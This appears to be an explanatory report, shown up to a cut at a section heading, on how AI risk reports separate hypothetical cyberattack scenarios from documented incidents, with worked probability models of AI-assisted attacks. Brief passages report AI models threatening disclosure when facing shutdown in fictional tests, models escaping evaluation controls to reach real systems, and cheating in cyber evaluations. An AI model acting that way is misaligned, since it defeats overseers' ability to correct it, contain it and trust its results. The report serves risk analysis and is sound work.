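# Hypothetical AI attack scenarios and documented incidents: how reports tell them apart

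## What is an illustrative attack scenario, and how does it differ from a documented incident?

An illustrative attack scenario describes an attack that its author does not claim has happened. The author builds it from evidence and assumptions to show what might be possible. A documented incident is a real event supported by evidence. A reader can name it, date it and, in the best cases, find that someone other than the original source has checked it. Reports on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, often contain both, and the two look alike because each has an attacker, a target, some steps and a loss.

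### Where scenarios come from, and who reads them

Most scenarios come from a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack what, by which steps, with what capability and what harm. Security engineers used threat models long before anyone worried about language models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how AI developers have adopted the method. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Analysts usually start with the worst outcomes they can identify, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure. They look for these in history (the Forum's examples are the NotPetya malware and the Morris Worm), expert surveys and workshops. They record their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. Then they write the scenario, specifying a type of attacker,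 a weakness, a technique, a sequence of stages and an estimate of the damage. They ask at which stage an AI system's help would make the most difference, and use the answer to decide what to test the system for and where to put safeguards.

An archetype is a scenario without the particulars, a generalised attack pattern that stands for many cases. The Frontier Model Forum uses two archetypes. In one, an AI model helps a non-expert carry out a destructive cyberattack, and in the other, an AI system automates much or all of an attack. Neither includes a specific victim or date. An analyst can derive an archetype from real attacks or from assumptions alone, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

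Reports describe attacks that have not occurred mainly because a new capability has no record of past harm. Even for ordinary computer security, *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering* (Dwivedi, 2024) criticizes threat lists drawn mainly from databases of past events, because they either leave things out or break attacks into pieces too small to manage. This criticism applies more strongly to a newly released system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accordingly recommends that collections of AI threat intelligence cover potential weaknesses and how someone might misuse them, as well as actual incidents.

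Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma", in which officials may impose measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. They write that harms from AI-generated media have a solid empirical base, while the case for some future risks relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A scenario is one way to present this thinner evidence to decision-makers.

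The reader is often a legislator, official or adviser who uses a report to reach a decision and may see only a summary or an excerpt. Bengio and colleagues wrote explicitly for policymakers. Developers also read scenarios, as test cases for their own safeguards, but they have the working papers and outsiders usually do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, credits one developer with publishing threat scenarios for each area of risk while keeping them general for security reasons. The reviewers still wanted the causal pathways published, with the sensitive parts removed, so that experts could check the reasoning. A published scenario can therefore be vague for a good reason, and readers cannot tell from the vagueness how much evidence supports it.

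### Five kinds of statement

In one invented attack, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision) breaks into the billing system of Northmere Water, a fictional company, and locks the customer records. In the table, the attack stays the same and only the evidence changes.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Conjecture | Invented: "An AI agent could break into Northmere Water's billing system and lock the customer records." |
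| Benchmark or cyber-range result | Invented: "In a simulated copy of Northmere Water's network, an AI agent reached the billing system and locked the customer records in three of ten attempts." |
| Demonstration | Invented: "With Northmere Water's consent, researchers used an AI agent to break into a spare installation of its billing system and lock a set of dummy records." |
| Test incident | Invented: "During a safety evaluation, and without anyone's authorisation, an AI agent left its simulated network, broke into Northmere Water's real billing system and locked the customer records." |
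| Documented incident | Invented: "On 4 May a criminal group used an AI agent to lock Northmere Water's customer records; the company has confirmed the loss and an outside firm has examined the logs." |

An illustrative scenario as a whole is always a conjecture, a claim about what might happen. Conjectures can be idle or very careful, and a scenario remains one however many test results its author builds into it.

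A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score an AI system's performance, and a cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can try attacks without touching real systems. Results from either are factual, but they only describe what happened in the test. The Frontier Model Forum lists some reasons for caution: a model's training data may have included the benchmark's questions, which inflates its score, and a cyber range may have no defenders.

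In a demonstration, also called a proof of concept, researchers show that an attack or technique works under conditions they control. One success is enough to show that something is possible, whereas a benchmark produces a rate that people can compare across systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for governments, companies and researchers, cites a well-known example in which Anthropic's researchers placed models from several companies in fictional corporate settings. Some of the models threatened to disclose sensitive information when they faced replacement or shutdown. The models actually made these threats, but the people they threatened were fictional, as were the companies in the scenarios.

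A test incident occurs when an AI system under evaluation or training acts on real outside systems or people without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of such events in the summer of 2026. In OpenAI's case, according to the World Internet Conference, a model circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure; in Anthropic's, misconfigured evaluation environments let models reach external systems.

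One documented incident is an espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group known as GTG-1002. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives its number in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and describes how the group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to speed up operations against critical infrastructure in several countries. Bengio and colleagues describe what is evidently the same campaign. In their account, a developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

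That last detail is typical. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of AI in the production of threat intelligence, observes that published threat reports are finished analyses and that the evidence behind them is almost never released. The study had to replay five real intrusion campaigns to get usable data. Documentation is thus a matter of degree, and it can cover one part of a story but not another. *Designing escalation criteria* also includes a toxicology case in which nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. An official could properly treat the case as real and AI's part in it as conjecture.

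The field's everyday terms do little to distinguish the five kinds. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat scenario* as a set of threat events, partly ordered in time, from one or more sources. A *threat event* need only have "the potential for causing undesirable consequences or impact". Neither definition requires that anything took place. Yet NIST also gives "threat campaign" as a synonym for "threat scenario", and people who investigate intrusions use "campaign" to mean something attackers really did.

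Definitions of "incident" also vary. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health department, repeats a NIST definition that includes "actual or potential jeopardy" to an information system. The World Internet Conference requires consequences, such as injury, disruption or loss of property. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for cases of AI systems scheming in real use. It excludes experiments and sandboxed tests, though it acknowledges that its automatic sorting makes mistakes. This exclusion is hard to apply to a test incident, which starts in a test but does its damage outside it.

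### "Could", "can", "did in a test" and "did"

The five kinds of statement differ largely in their verbs. "An agent could lock the records" means that nothing rules the attack out under certain assumptions. "An agent can lock the records" is a general claim about ability, even when the writer has a single experiment in mind. "An agent locked the records in a test" reports an event and its conditions. "An agent locked the records", with no qualification, reports a real-world event.

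Moving from one of these claims to another requires more evidence. To go from "did in a test" to "can", a writer needs some reason to think the test resembles the setting where the attack would happen. Sometimes a result does not even hold in another test. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Systems have improved considerably since those 2025 results, but it is still a mistake to infer a general ability from one score. Bengio and colleagues add that most evaluations test isolated skills, so a system may do well on each without being tested on the complete attack.

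Showing that an AI system can carry out an attack does not show that one has happened. An incident also requires a person with a motive who makes the attempt or, in a test incident, a system that goes beyond what it was directed to do. Conversely, an incident is weak evidence of what an AI system can do alone. The GTG-1002 operators used an AI tool but relied on human judgement at the critical points, so their operation does not show that the tool could do the same unaided.

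The word "could" adds a little more ambiguity because it is also the past tense of "can". In the invented case, "the agent could lock the records" might be a speculation about next year or a laboratory result from last week. For a test incident, "did in a test" is misleading because the event began in a test but reached records that belonged to a real company.

A scenario can be useful without recording a real event, just as a flood map is useful when it shows water in streets that have never flooded. Sound benchmarks, a convincing demonstration and conservative assumptions can support a scenario, but they do not make it a record of an incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this distinction when coding evidence. It does not code a successful attack in a controlled environment as an operational incident, and where a source supports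 several steps of an attack, it does not treat that source as proof that the steps work in sequence. If a real company lost its records in exactly the way the Northmere example describes, the example would look like a good forecast, but the record of the incident would be what investigators wrote about the real company.

A reader might want to know both whether a described attack happened and how good the evidence is. Each step of a careful scenario may be better supported by evidence than the main claim of a thinly sourced incident report.

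### Three ways a label can fail

An evidence label is the wording, field or mark that shows readers what kind of evidence supports the description of an attack. "Invented:" in the table above is an evidence label, and a carefully chosen verb can also serve as one. A label can fail in three ways.

An editor who prints the Northmere conjecture under the heading "Case study: the attack on Northmere Water" has falsely labeled an invented attack as a real case. A label can also be false without containing a false word. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns of "source laundering", in which an AI-generated answer puts a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports, and readers assume the claims there have been verified. The publisher exists and may well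 have written something relevant, but it did not vouch for the claim in question.

An author may also leave an invented story unlabelled, writing it in the plain present tense ("the agent enters the billing system and locks the records") and leaving readers to work out whether it happened. Specialists will usually recognise an illustrative scenario, but a policy reader may have no reason to know that reports include them.

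A report can also label its data correctly but put the label where readers may miss it. The World Internet Conference gives figures from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which collects media reports of AI "incidents and hazards". The figures are about 2,700 records for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The heading over the chart of monthly figures mentions only incidents. "Hazards" appears in the smaller line beneath, and a footnote explains that growth in records is not the same as growth in actual incidence. Someone who copies only the heading into a briefing note leaves out both the hazards and the caveat.

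An author can correct a false label or add a missing one. A label that readers never see is a harder problem, because the author may have labeled the text honestly and someone else may have quoted it without the label. Authors therefore need to work out what to write, and where, so that a reader who sees only one paragraph can still tell whether it describes a hypothetical scenario or a documented incident.

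## How is a scenario built from benchmark results and assumptions?

To label a scenario accurately, an author needs to know which parts came from observation and which from judgement. Developers do not always state their judgements. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that risk assessments before a model's release routinely leave the assumed attacker implicit.

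*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, developed by a team led from the organisation SaferAI. Each model takes an AI system's benchmark score as input and produces an expected economic loss per year. The paper sets out its assumptions at length, so an outsider can follow a scenario from the score to the loss.

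The numbers in such a model are measured, estimated or assumed. Measured numbers come from tests or records of past attacks. Estimates are considered guesses by a person or a language model. Assumptions are values or rules that the modellers set themselves.

### Choosing the attacks

Murray and colleagues define an attack by its attacker, target and method. They rate attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They sort targets into four groups, starting from US and British lists of critical infrastructure. This gives far too many combinations to model, so Murray and colleagues favour attacks with a long history, drop unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists against infrastructure, remove near-duplicates and keep only cases where they expect AI to help the attacker noticeably. Four security experts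 helped refine the list.

The nine remaining scenarios are phishing by amateurs, data theft with purchased passwords, the theft of logins for resale, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), ransomware against small firms and against large ones, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites, and state espionage. The team drew on history to choose them, but the selection is still a judgement. They chose attacks in which they expected AI to help, so a finding that AI helps in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

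Murray and colleagues began with a list of attack methods from Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on a catalogue kept by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which held more than 12,000 real cases where someone had used or tried to use AI in a cyberattack, and derived seven archetypes from them. Murray and colleagues list these as phishing, malware, denial of service, man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties), SQL injection and cross-site scripting (two ways of inserting hostile code into a website or its database), and zero-day attacks (exploiting flaws still unknown to the software's maker).

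Because these archetypes come from observed activity, a reader can infer that people have attempted this sort of attack with some AI involvement, at least as far as Google's analysts could see, though perhaps no single attack matched the pattern from start to finish. Rodriguez and colleagues went beyond the record when they looked for the phases of each archetype that AI was most likely to disrupt, because that concerns what could happen.

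The nine scenarios are further from documented incidents than the DeepMind categories are. Murray and colleagues found those categories incomplete because phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, so they worked out the full sequences with experts. They nevertheless describe these sequences as archetypes too.

### Breaking an attack into steps

The team broke each scenario into steps because "ransomware against a small firm" is too coarse to be given a sensible probability. They used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network, moving between machines or taking data out, and techniques for achieving each one. Zhang points out that such frameworks describe behaviour that people have already observed. The individual steps are therefore well documented even when nobody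 has seen an attacker combine them in the scenario's order.

Murray and colleagues included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. They assumed that each step either succeeds or fails and that the attacker must succeed at all of them. The team acknowledges that its models therefore miss partial successes in real intrusions, such as when an attacker copies only half the data, or gets in but leaves traces that cause trouble later. In some scenarios they set the probability of successful reconnaissance at 100%, reasoning that an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, and accounted for those failures by lowering the number of attempts.

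### Setting a baseline from past attacks

The team next estimated the risk if AI gave attackers negligible help, using figures from security journalism, government agencies, law enforcement and security companies. An expert reviewed each model. Most of the statistics cover roughly the previous two to three years, which the team treats as a period before attackers used AI widely.

The baseline uses data from real attacks more directly than any other part of the scenario, but much of that data is missing. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many attempts failed. In a hypothetical case with 20 known successes, the rate would be 50% if the attackers made 40 attempts and 0.5% if they made 4,000. Murray and colleagues found that sources gave widely different values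 for the same statistic and rarely gave success rates for individual steps. The baseline therefore combines measurements with estimates where data is missing.

### Turning a score into a probability

The models so far contain no AI. To add it, the team reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. It rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to grade the answers. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and used the hardest task an AI system can solve as the measure of that system's ability.

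They then asked experts to suppose that an AI system can solve a given task and all the easier ones, and to estimate the chance that a particular attacker would succeed at a particular step with that system's help. Testers can measure the system's score, but Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data links that score to the attacker's chances. Controlled trials could supply some of this data at considerable cost, but no one can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking an espionage target.

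Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. For each value, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. A single scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, or 50 sets of figures per expert per round, so the panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small firm. Even with this procedure, one expert gave a figure about a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

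For the other eight scenarios, the team got its estimates by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented security experts, and one human expert reviewed the output for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where both human and model estimates were available, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' figures implied much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times as large, although both started from the same benchmarks and attack steps.

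### Combining the estimates in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends only on the quantities with arrows pointing into it. In these models, arrows start at the benchmark score and run to the chance of success at each step, the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year and the damage from a successful attack.

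The chance that an attack with *n* necessary steps succeeds follows from the product rule:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ means that the first step succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". Under this rule, the chance of finishing falls with each added step, so an attack with ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success has only about a 35% chance of finishing. The "given that" matters because steps often depend on the same skill. Suppose half of all attackers can complete both of two steps and the other half can complete neither. The chance of completing both is 0.5, but treating the steps as independent gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

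Murray and colleagues simplified the experts' task by asking for each step's probability given only the step before it. This is exact if success at one step implies that all the earlier ones succeeded, and an approximation otherwise. Where an attacker can use either of two independent techniques, the chance that at least one succeeds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). With invented chances of 0.3 and 0.4, this gives 0.58.

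The expected yearly loss is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. A 20% rise in all four roughly doubles the loss (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). To account for the experts' uncertainty, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses. Each round uses only one expert's distributions, so one expert's pessimistic estimates are not mixed with another's optimistic ones.

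With AI at the level of October 2025, seven of the nine risk models gave a higher expected loss than the baseline. The losses rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The team also found that the language model often gave narrower ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, a flaw that lowered the average.

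Amateur phishing showed the largest increase at the October 2025 level. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the scores do little to support this result, and no human panel estimated the scenario. The result may still well be right, because language models readily write personalised emails.

Murray and colleagues list limits that tend to skew their totals in different directions. They did not model how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, which could make the estimated losses too high. They asked for averages, which may give too little weight to rare catastrophes, and their method does not cover entirely new kinds of attack. They also assumed attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system. They call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons between risks can be useful.

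### One measurement, two answers

A smaller calculation shows how much the assumptions can matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to finish it. The attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these fall into nine milestones and end with the theft of data from a protected internal database.

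AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. The product rule helps explain how a score can double so fast. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an increase in the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough.

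Ten attempts are a small sample. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval by finding every underlying success rate *p* for which a result of 0.6 would lie within 1.96 standard errors. The ends of the interval solve this equation:

(0.6 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 10

The bounds are about 0.31 and 0.83. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. It accounts only for chance variation in the results, not for how closely the cyber range resembles a real company.

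AISI acknowledges that the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The test also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has that access, but says it cannot be sure whether well-defended ones would fall. A real network may have no route for an attack, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that the test network contains an intentional one.

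To get from 0.6 to the chance that one would-be attacker succeeds against one defended company within one year, someone has to supply at least three more probabilities. Those in the table are all invented.

| Quantity | Origin | Higher guesses | Lower guesses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The AI system finishes the simulated attack | Measured | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The result carries over to a defended network | Invented | 0.5 | 0.1 |
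| The attacker has access to the model | Invented | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| An attacker with access makes an attempt | Invented | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Chance of a successful attack** | **Product** | **0.075** | **0.0036** |

Both columns use the same measurement, but the higher guesses produce a result about 21 times as large as the lower ones. If 1,000 such attackers each made at most one attempt a year, the higher guesses would imply an average of 75 successful attacks a year, and the lower guesses three or four.

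Running the test more times would not close this gap. Replacing 0.6 with the ends of its Wilson interval gives 0.039 to 0.104 with the higher guesses and 0.0019 to 0.0050 with the lower ones, and these ranges do not overlap. Even a perfect score would give 0.125 and 0.006. By the summer of 2026, according to UK AISI and CAISI, the best models were finishing The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but using 7 in 10 would raise both answers by only a sixth.

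Evidence about the other three numbers would help, and some exists. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) bears on whether results carry over. It describes tests on real systems in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, none of them in the hardest category, while an earlier model solved 34. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026), a second-hand account from a security company, adds that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings are reasons not to simply apply a range score to a well-defended network, but they do not establish whether the right figure for an ordinary company is 0.5 or 0.1.

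Access depends on the model. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos over cybersecurity concerns, as Zhang notes, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Murray and colleagues in effect set the access factor to 1, reasoning that determined attackers can get around most safeguards. A scenario that does the same here should use the score of the model it assumes attackers can get. The open-weight Kimi K3 is easy to get but finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, so its availability doesn't justify using Mythos Preview's 0.6.

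Benchmarks don't measure how likely an attacker is to try. An author has to estimate that probability from knowledge of criminals and states, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that an attempt is certain.

The measured figure of 0.6 is also uncertain. AISI expects performance to improve if models can process more text than the current limit allows, which would make the figure too low. But in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to check how a model reached its score before using it. The table also has no row for the initial break-in to the network. Adding one would lower both answers, unless the scenario treated the break-in as certain.

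### Why more detail cannot make a story more probable

The missing row is an example of the general rule that adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable. If A is the original story and B is the added detail, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Since P(B | A) is at most 1, the product is at most P(A).

Suppose there is a 0.02 probability that an AI agent will lock the customer records of Northmere Water, a fictional company, this year. A more detailed scenario adds that the agent gets in through a contractor's account and attacks on a holiday weekend. If 30% of such attacks came through a contractor's account and 10% of those fell on a holiday weekend, the detailed scenario would have a probability of 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.0006. Whatever the numbers, the detailed scenario can't be more likely than the simple one, because the simple one comes true whenever the detailed one does.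 People still often judge the detailed scenario to be more likely.

The rule applies only to a story and a less detailed version of it. A detailed description of a common fraud may be far more probable than a one-line prediction that the power grid will collapse. Details can also give a reader new information. If the contractor's account is a weakness that Northmere had overlooked, learning about it is a good reason to raise the short story's probability above 0.02. The fuller story's probability may rise too, but it still cannot exceed the short one's.

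A risk can therefore be serious even if one detailed scenario is improbable. The agent might also get in through a stolen laptop or an unpatched server, and the chance that the records end up locked includes every route. Murray and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to model cyber risk as a whole. They often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimates more accurate, so covering more of the total risk with the same accuracy would have taken many more scenarios.

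## How do published reports label their scenarios?

Authors who invent an attack usually say so. The notice may be on the cover, in a preface, in a chapter title, in a table's column heading or directly above the story. Sometimes only the choice of verb shows that the attack is hypothetical.

Six documents show the range of approaches. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveys how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI, and has a whole chapter of scenarios. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2020), by the security company Trend Micro, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the EU's police agency Europol, deals with crime. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines how people might cause a global catastrophe with AI powerful enough to transform society. In *Frontier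 AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report advises developers on writing scenarios. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, explained the risks to members of the US Congress.

The last column of the table shows whether a reader who sees only one paragraph or table entry copied from a report can still tell if the attack is hypothetical.

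| Report | Where the label stands | Tense and mood | Invented names and dates | Assumptions listed? | Does the label survive copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Chapter preface, and a heading over at least two of four stories | Mostly plain present; two stories in the past tense | Many names; one day and month without a year | In general terms, in an earlier chapter | Only if the heading comes too |
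| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Introduction and chapter titles | "Might", "could" and "speculatively", mixed with plain present | Mostly real names and dates | Trends and past cases, within the text | Where the verb carries it |
| Martin | Introduction and a column heading | Plain present | An invented company beside real countries | A baseline and rough scores | In the table, if the column heading comes too |
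| Liu and colleagues | Earlier in the same paragraph | "May", then plain present | None | For the tests, not for the imagined attacks | Only if the whole paragraph comes too |
| Frontier Model Forum | A column heading, "Threshold" | Differs by company; some entries have no verb | None | The Forum tells developers to state them | Not for entries without a verb |
| Meserole | The verbs | "Have used" for the past, "will likely" for the future | None | Briefly, within the argument | Yes, but the footnoted sources may not |

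### Notices in a preface

Brundage and colleagues explain how to interpret their scenarios before presenting them. They write that the examples "illustrate a range of plausible uses" and are not "definitive forecasts", because some might prove technically impossible within five years and others might be possible but never happen. They also warn that the list is incomplete.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) states that some of its scenarios are "already occurring in limited form today", but does not identify them. The scenarios are mostly written in the present tense. One entry describes cybercriminals who use AI to automate routine parts of their work, such as processing payments or talking to ransomware victims. Readers can't tell from the entry whether this was a forecast or a description of what criminals were already doing in 2018.

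Brundage and colleagues settle some of the doubt about computer attacks in a later chapter, where they write that they know of no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks. They say the only publicly disclosed offensive uses are experiments by "white hat" researchers, who look for weaknesses in order to fix them. They add that investigators might struggle to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation. Readers of the scenarios need this information, but it appears in a section that they say readers may skip if the subject doesn't interest them.

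Labels can also go out of date. The chapter's five-year horizon ended in early 2023. Its sentence about documented evidence was sound when Brundage and colleagues wrote it, but it no longer held after the 2025 account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A reader who sees one of these scenarios in a slide deck today needs to know that it dates from 2018 almost as much as that it is hypothetical.

Martin is more direct, writing in his introduction, "These stories are speculative". He explains that researchers have studied deliberate misuse of advanced AI less closely than the danger of AI systems seizing power themselves, so a concrete story helps people make sure they are discussing the same risk. He then summarises his main scenarios in a table with a column headed "Illustrative Scenario", a label that is easy to copy along with the stories. A few pages later he retells some of them, including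 "21st Century Visigoths", in a list under category names such as "Decay". Anyone who copies a story from the list has to remember to add a label.

### Present and future in separate chapters

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol tried to separate documented misuse from hypothetical misuse by covering them in different chapters of their report. One chapter covers present misuse, for which there are "documented cases and research", and another covers future misuse, for which there is "no evidence or literature yet". This is clearer than a general warning, since the reader only has to know which chapter a passage comes from. However, both chapters include material that doesn't fit their definitions.

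Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol include research results, proofs of concept and conversations among criminals in their chapter "The Present State of Malicious Uses and Abuses of AI", as long as these are documented and verifiable. None of this material has to involve a real attack, but a reader could easily assume from the title that the chapter is about crimes. Much of its section on malware describes tools that researchers presented at security conferences. One is DeepLocker, which IBM researchers built to show how malware could use AI to hide its target. The chapter introduces DeepLocker as research but later discusses how hard it is to stop "attacks such as DeepLocker", which, read alone, sounds like advice about something already in circulation.

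At one point the report describes AI-enhanced malware attacks as "mostly theoretical", the work of academics and security researchers, but then calls the techniques they studied "proof that criminals are already taking steps" to use AI more widely. Research by security specialists is not evidence of what criminals are doing. There may well have been other evidence, since the team also looked at underground forums, but the report doesn't cite it there.

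The chapter on the future has the opposite fault, because its title is so broad that it can make real events look hypothetical. The chapter includes Cerber, a family of ransomware whose makers, according to the report, had already adopted a component designed to get past machine-learning defences. It also mentions existing cases in which private investors worked out the algorithms of an electronic marketplace and manipulated share prices. A reader who trusted the title would assume that neither had happened.

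The same chapter contains one of the clearest passages in the report. In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 phones through German streets, and Google Maps registered them as a traffic jam. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol give the date, Weckert's name and the fact that this was a legitimate artwork before discussing how someone "might" abuse the same weakness. Readers are unlikely to confuse the real event with the conjecture because the change of verb separates them.

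A reader may not see the chapter title. The footer on each page of the report gives the page number and the report's title, which mentions neither the present nor the future. A photocopy of page 48, on AI-supported ransomware, therefore lacks the chapter's label. The verbs still give some indication that the attacks are hypothetical, since the report says they "might emerge".

Two versions of the press release differ in whether the headline mentions future threats. Trend Micro's *New Report Finds that Criminals Leverage AI for Malicious Use* (2020) puts "current and future threats" in the line below its main headline, while UNICRI (2020) used that second line as the headline. Both releases open with the same sentence about "current and predicted" crimes. Trend Micro's headline may fit some of the report's contents, such as the uses of deepfakes, but it does not describe the section on malware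 well.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a roundtable with experts from universities, industry and government. Its subtitle, "Current Status and Future Risks", indicates that the report covers both, but not which claims belong to which category. People who quote from a report also rarely include its subtitle.

### Stories with names and dates

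Brundage and colleagues wrote four of their scenarios as short stories. One is about Jackie, who manages a security robot and opens a malware-infected brochure for model trains. Another is about WannaLaugh, ransomware that demands 300 euros from tens of millions of people. Both come under the heading "Hypothetical scenario:" and use the present tense.

Invented names also help readers recognize a scenario as hypothetical. Readers who remember WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, will easily see that WannaLaugh is a joke about it. But the story also cites a real paper on finding software flaws and compares the technique with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The citation supports one technical step, not the idea that criminals would build WannaLaugh, but a hurried reader may think it supports the whole story.

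A third story is written as an official document titled "Incident Interim Report" and dated 3 June, without a year. It describes in the past tense how a cleaning robot killed a finance minister. In the story, there is security-camera footage, and investigators have traced the robot to a shop in Potsdam, near Berlin, where someone paid for it in cash. The title also includes "BMF", the real abbreviation of Germany's finance ministry. If someone copies the text from the title onwards, the only sign that it is invented is the minister's name, Dr. Brenda Gusmile, which a German reader would not recognise but a foreign reader might not question.

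The fourth story is also in the past tense but is much less likely to confuse readers. Avinash, an angry citizen, orders materials for a protest, and a police officer whose software has flagged him as a threat then confronts him at work. Few readers would mistake the story for an investigation, because it includes dialogue and Avinash's thoughts. Its literary form shows that it is fiction, whereas the form of the incident report suggests that the events really happened.

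Martin's stories have titles that suit novels, such as "Silent Strings" and "Heaven on Earth", and one features an invented company called AdvanTech. He also uses real countries. In "60-Second War", China invades Taiwan and a catastrophic global conflict follows. Readers are unlikely to mistake that scenario for news, because they would have heard about the war. A story in which criminals lock an unnamed clinic's records is easier to mistake for a real incident, because it resembles many real cases and readers cannot rule it out from memory. An invented attack needs its own label more when it is modest and plausible.

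### When the verb is the label

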